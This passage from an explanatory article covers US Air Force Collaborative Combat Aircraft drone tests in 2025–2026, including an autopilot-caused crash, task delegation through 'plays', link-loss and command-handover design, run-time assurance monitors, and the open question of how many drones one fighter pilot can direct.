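The first tests used other drones in place of CCAs. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to command an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The commands passed through a computer module that makes new software easier to add to the fighter, as TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* explains. In December, Hivemind flew two BQM-177As, which the US Navy normally uses as targets, off California.

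Both CCA designs flew with mission software in February 2026. A YFQ-42A used Collins Aerospace's Sidekick program to carry out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours (Military Times, 2026). Hivemind made its first flight on a YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert (Shield AI, *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft*, 2026). Anduril had planned to fly the YFQ-44A semi-autonomously from the start and expected this to let it skip parts of the usual testing (Losey, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*, 2025).

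On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, destroying the aircraft but injuring nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president says the autopilot was a new high-performance design for this prototype. General Atomics corrected the software, and flights resumed on 21 May after a joint review with the Air Force.

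An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight to work out how much lift to produce, and its centre of gravity to predict how strongly the nose will respond to a control surface. If the centre of gravity is further back than the software assumes, the same control movement raises the nose more than intended. The stated cause therefore lies in the flight control software, a level below the pilot or mission software that gives it orders. Such a fault can affect every aircraft that runs the same program. *GURU* cites a similar concern about nuclear plants, where engineers considering how several systems could fail together worry most about software faults shared by identical copies.

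Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash vindicated the decision to accept more risk in testing and less in operations. His claim has some support, since the prototype crashed without killing anyone and before the Air Force had a fleet in service. But one repaired fault does not show that the tests will find the other serious ones.

Also in April, the U.S. Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which prepares CCAs for service, began developing tactics for the YFQ-44A during an Air Force exercise in California. During the summer, both designs flew beside crewed fighters, but the fighter crews did not control them.

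An F-22 pilot first directed a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) in early October 2026. According to the Air Force, the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, whose software carried them out with manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). On 26 October, Shield AI's software, Hivemind, flew several CCAs in formation (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). This was the first CCA formation flight, and the aircraft also practised tactics against opponents beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

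By 3 December, two aircraft of each design had left Nevada for Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida that focuses on networks and command. The direct flight of about 1,785 miles was itself a test. The FAA restricts where uncrewed aircraft may fly, including military ones, and Trevithick and Altman consider it certain that crewed aircraft escorted the drones, which are designed to fight alongside an F-22.

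Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, said in September that Emerald Flag would be the first live test of the whole chain of CCA operations and the first time CCAs joined a combined force of older and newer fighters. He expected a small start. He wanted to find out whether the radio and the pilot's buttons worked, and thought it just as valuable for pilots to begin trusting the CCAs.

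### Naming a task instead of steering

A fighter pilot has no time to steer a second aircraft turn by turn. In a method of delegation called "plays", after the set moves in American football, the pilot names a task and its limits, and the software chooses the manoeuvres. The directives in the October test seem to have worked similarly.

Suppose the pilot wants an unarmed drone to photograph a bridge 60 kilometres away. Without automation, the pilot would have to enter the route, set the height, aim the camera, start it and bring the drone back. A script could run these steps in a fixed order, but the pictures would be useless if cloud lay between the bridge and the height in the script. With a play, the pilot selects "photograph", touches the bridge on a map and sets the limits:

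- Stay between 3,000 and 6,000 metres.
- Keep out of a marked area north of the bridge.
- Return within 13 minutes.
- If the link fails, finish the task and return by the southern route.

At 200 metres per second, the drone needs five minutes each way, which leaves three minutes at the bridge. If there is cloud at 5,000 metres, the software can take the drone down to 4,000 without the pilot's permission. If the cloud extends down to 2,500 metres, the software must request permission to go lower. A pilot who takes two minutes to answer leaves only one minute for the photographs, so the request should show the deadline for an answer.

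The pilot and the designers must also agree before the flight how the software will handle each kind of decision. It can act and inform the pilot, announce an action and carry it out unless the pilot objects within a set time, or offer several options and wait for the pilot to choose. The second method is risky over an unreliable link, because the drone acts if it receives no objection, and a broken link can block the objection or the announcement itself. The drone should start the countdown only when the cockpit equipment confirms that the message is on the display, and cancel the action if the link fails before the countdown ends, although the pilot may still not have looked at the display.

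Delegation makes the drone's exact path harder to predict. In 30 seconds at 200 metres per second, it could travel six kilometres in almost any direction. A pilot flying nearby needs to see which play is active, how far it has progressed, where the drone is due to turn next and what would change the plan. The pilot must also know the drone's remaining fuel and what it will do if the link fails.

The limits make this much easier. A pilot who knows that the drone will stay above 3,000 metres can safely fly well below that height without knowing how the software chooses its route. But this works only if the drone keeps to its limits, and engineers have to confirm separately that it does.

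### When the link fails

An enemy can jam a CCA's link, so designers should treat losing the link as routine. A drone photographing the bridge can reasonably finish the task after losing contact, because it is unarmed and its limits still apply. But if the pilot might need to withdraw permission as the situation changes, the drone should break off the task when it loses contact.

A partial failure is more confusing. Suppose the pilot orders the drone back after four minutes and receives no reply. If the order was lost, the drone is still heading for the bridge and will return after 13 minutes. If only the reply was lost, the drone has already turned around and will arrive after about eight minutes. More messages cannot remove all doubt while the link is unreliable, because each confirmation can also get lost. Unless a sensor shows where the drone is, the pilot has to keep clear of both possible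 routes until the drone returns or the 13 minutes are over. A fixed return route and a deadline at least limit this uncertainty.

### Two people with a claim to command

Ground operators and fighter pilots will have to pass command of CCAs to each other. The US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want to exchange control of their drones seamlessly, according to Trevithick and Altman. But if nobody notices an exchange, both people may think they are in command, or each may think the other is.

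Suppose a ground operator hands a drone to pilot A, whose link then fails. The operator takes the drone back and gives it to pilot B. When A's link recovers, A doesn't know about the handover to B and sends the drone a new order.

One solution is for the drone to store its commander's name and a number that increases with each handover. After A hands over to B, an order from A carries an old number, so the drone rejects it and sends back B's name. The discovery service for delivery drones over Dallas uses a similar check to reject flight plans based on outdated information. The drone is a good place to keep this record because every order has to reach it. The operator must not tell B that the handover is complete until the drone has confirmed it. If the drone is out of contact, nobody can take command, and it must follow the instructions it already has.

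But giving one person all the authority can be too strict. A ground operator may notice an overheating engine while the fighter pilot is busy. A sensible rule would allow only the commander to assign tasks but let either person end one. A drone that suddenly turns for home may cross the fighter's path, so both people need to know in advance what it will do when it breaks off, and both must receive a message when it does. Otherwise, the fighter pilot might order the drone to continue, much as the Überlingen controller unknowingly contradicted the advisory.

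### Testing software that chooses its own manoeuvres

Anduril tested the link between fighters and its CCA in simulation before the October flight. In software-in-the-loop testing, the flight program runs with a simulated aircraft on an ordinary computer. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds the actual onboard equipment, which can reveal delays and faulty connections. Engineers can repeat dangerous situations thousands of times in simulation, but the simulated aircraft may contain the same mistakes as the software. For example, every simulated take-off will look normal if engineers enter the same wrong centre of gravity in both.

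The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, lets engineers test such software in flight with people on board. In 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A who could switch the software off. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said they never had to during the dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which would have been much riskier without a pilot ready to take over.

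Safety pilots can correct an error only if they have time to notice it. DARPA said the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that closing speed, they would cover the distance in little more than a second. The safety pilots therefore protected the X-62A mainly against errors that developed more slowly, and their clean record is weak evidence that they could have prevented a sudden turn into the other aircraft. A CCA has no one on board, so it lacks even this protection.

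Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A in 2024 while software flew it. He thinks simulations and exercises will be key to operators' trust in CCAs, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026). Both can also teach pilots when to distrust the software, if the scenarios include its failures.

### A simple monitor over a complex program

Run-time assurance limits what the complex software can do in flight. In a common form, the Simplex architecture, the complex program normally flies the aircraft while a much simpler monitor checks its state. *GURU* explains that the monitor switches control to a verified fallback when the aircraft approaches a safety limit. Many F-16s already have a similar system to protect the pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up, even if the pilot has lost consciousness.

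For a minimum height, the monitor has to switch no later than

h_switch = h_min + vd + v²/(2a)

where h_min is the minimum height, v the rate of descent, d the delay before the pull-up begins and a the upward acceleration during it. With a descent of 100 metres per second, a delay of half a second and an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 50 metres before the pull-up and 250 during it. The monitor must therefore act at least 300 metres above the minimum. At half the rate of descent, it can wait until about 88 metres above it.

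The proof has to cover the monitor, the switch and the pull-up, but not the mission software that commanded the descent. This makes it much smaller than a proof about every possible tactic. It also lets engineers improve the mission software without repeating the proof, which matters because the Air Force wants to upgrade that software often.

The proof still depends on correct data about the aircraft. Suppose the wings can produce lift equal to three times the assumed weight. With gravity rounded to 10, this gives the example's acceleration of 20 metres per second squared. If the aircraft is actually 25 percent heavier, the acceleration falls to 14, and the aircraft descends about 407 metres in total. A monitor that acted at 300 metres would let it drop 107 metres below the minimum. The numbers are invented, but the April crash shows that software can get an aircraft's weight wrong. A fallback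 that uses the same autopilot, or the same wrong weight, would not provide independent protection.

Limits can also conflict. A minimum-height monitor may require a climb while another aircraft is directly above. Designers have to decide which limit takes priority, or make the monitor act early enough to satisfy both. The fighter pilot needs an immediate message whenever the fallback takes over, because the drone is no longer flying the play the display shows.

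Run-time assurance cannot prevent mistakes that stay within its limits. A drone that photographs the wrong bridge at a safe height and returns on time would pass every check. The monitor prevents only a specified set of dangerous failures, so simulation and flight tests have to show that the software usually does the task well.

### How many drones can one fighter pilot direct?

After the 2025 test with the MQ-20, Lockheed Martin (2025) described a future in which pilots of single-seat aircraft command drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces". Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, has been less confident. On 1 December 2026, he said that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators, as Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. He was speaking about operators in general,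 but added that commanding CCAs would have to become largely intuitive. Neither statement measures workload, but Cropsey's carries some weight because his office oversees the development and testing of such aircraft.

The flight tests cannot settle the disagreement. The MQ-20 flight, the February software tests, the October flight and the formation were all demonstrations without a comparison group. They show that the equipment and software can work together. In both the 2025 MQ-20 test and the October 2026 test, the F-22 pilot directed one drone, so neither shows what happens with several. The formation involved several CCAs, but it tested how well the software coordinates them and did not test how much attention they demand from a pilot who is also flying a fighter. For the same reason, the simulated teams of 200 aircraft in *GURU* provide little evidence about a pilot's workload.

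There is better evidence that plays reduce the work of directing drones. In a simulation comparing plays with scripts and step-by-step commands, people using plays reacted faster, did better on a second task and rated their workload lower. This supports using plays, but it does not establish how many drones a fighter pilot can direct. In a 2011 flight demonstration, one operator used plays to supervise two real aircraft and two simulated ones, again without a comparison group.

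Civil remote pilots found that they could comfortably manage about three large drones at most, and they were not also flying an aircraft themselves. Suppose flying the fighter takes up 60 percent of a pilot's time, directing each drone takes up another 5 percent, and performance suffers above 70 percent. The pilot can then direct two drones. If an enemy aircraft appears and flying the fighter alone takes up 70 percent, the pilot has no time left to direct either drone. The pilot would most need their help then, but the drones would have to continue safely without new orders.

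One pilot can therefore plausibly direct several CCAs on a quiet reconnaissance flight, but there is little evidence yet that a pilot can do so in combat. Researchers could test this by having the same pilots fly comparable simulated missions with zero, one, two and four CCAs, in random order. They should measure how well the pilots fly and fight as well as how well the CCAs do their tasks, because a pilot may keep up with the CCAs by neglecting the fighter.

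Such an experiment would need many repetitions. If pilots missed 5 percent of radio calls with one drone and 10 percent with four, the researchers would need about 430 calls in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At 20 calls per mission, that is about 22 missions per condition, or 88 across all four conditions. The total would be somewhat higher because calls to the same pilot are not independent. Researchers could run that many missions in a simulator in a few weeks, but not in a single exercise with four drones.
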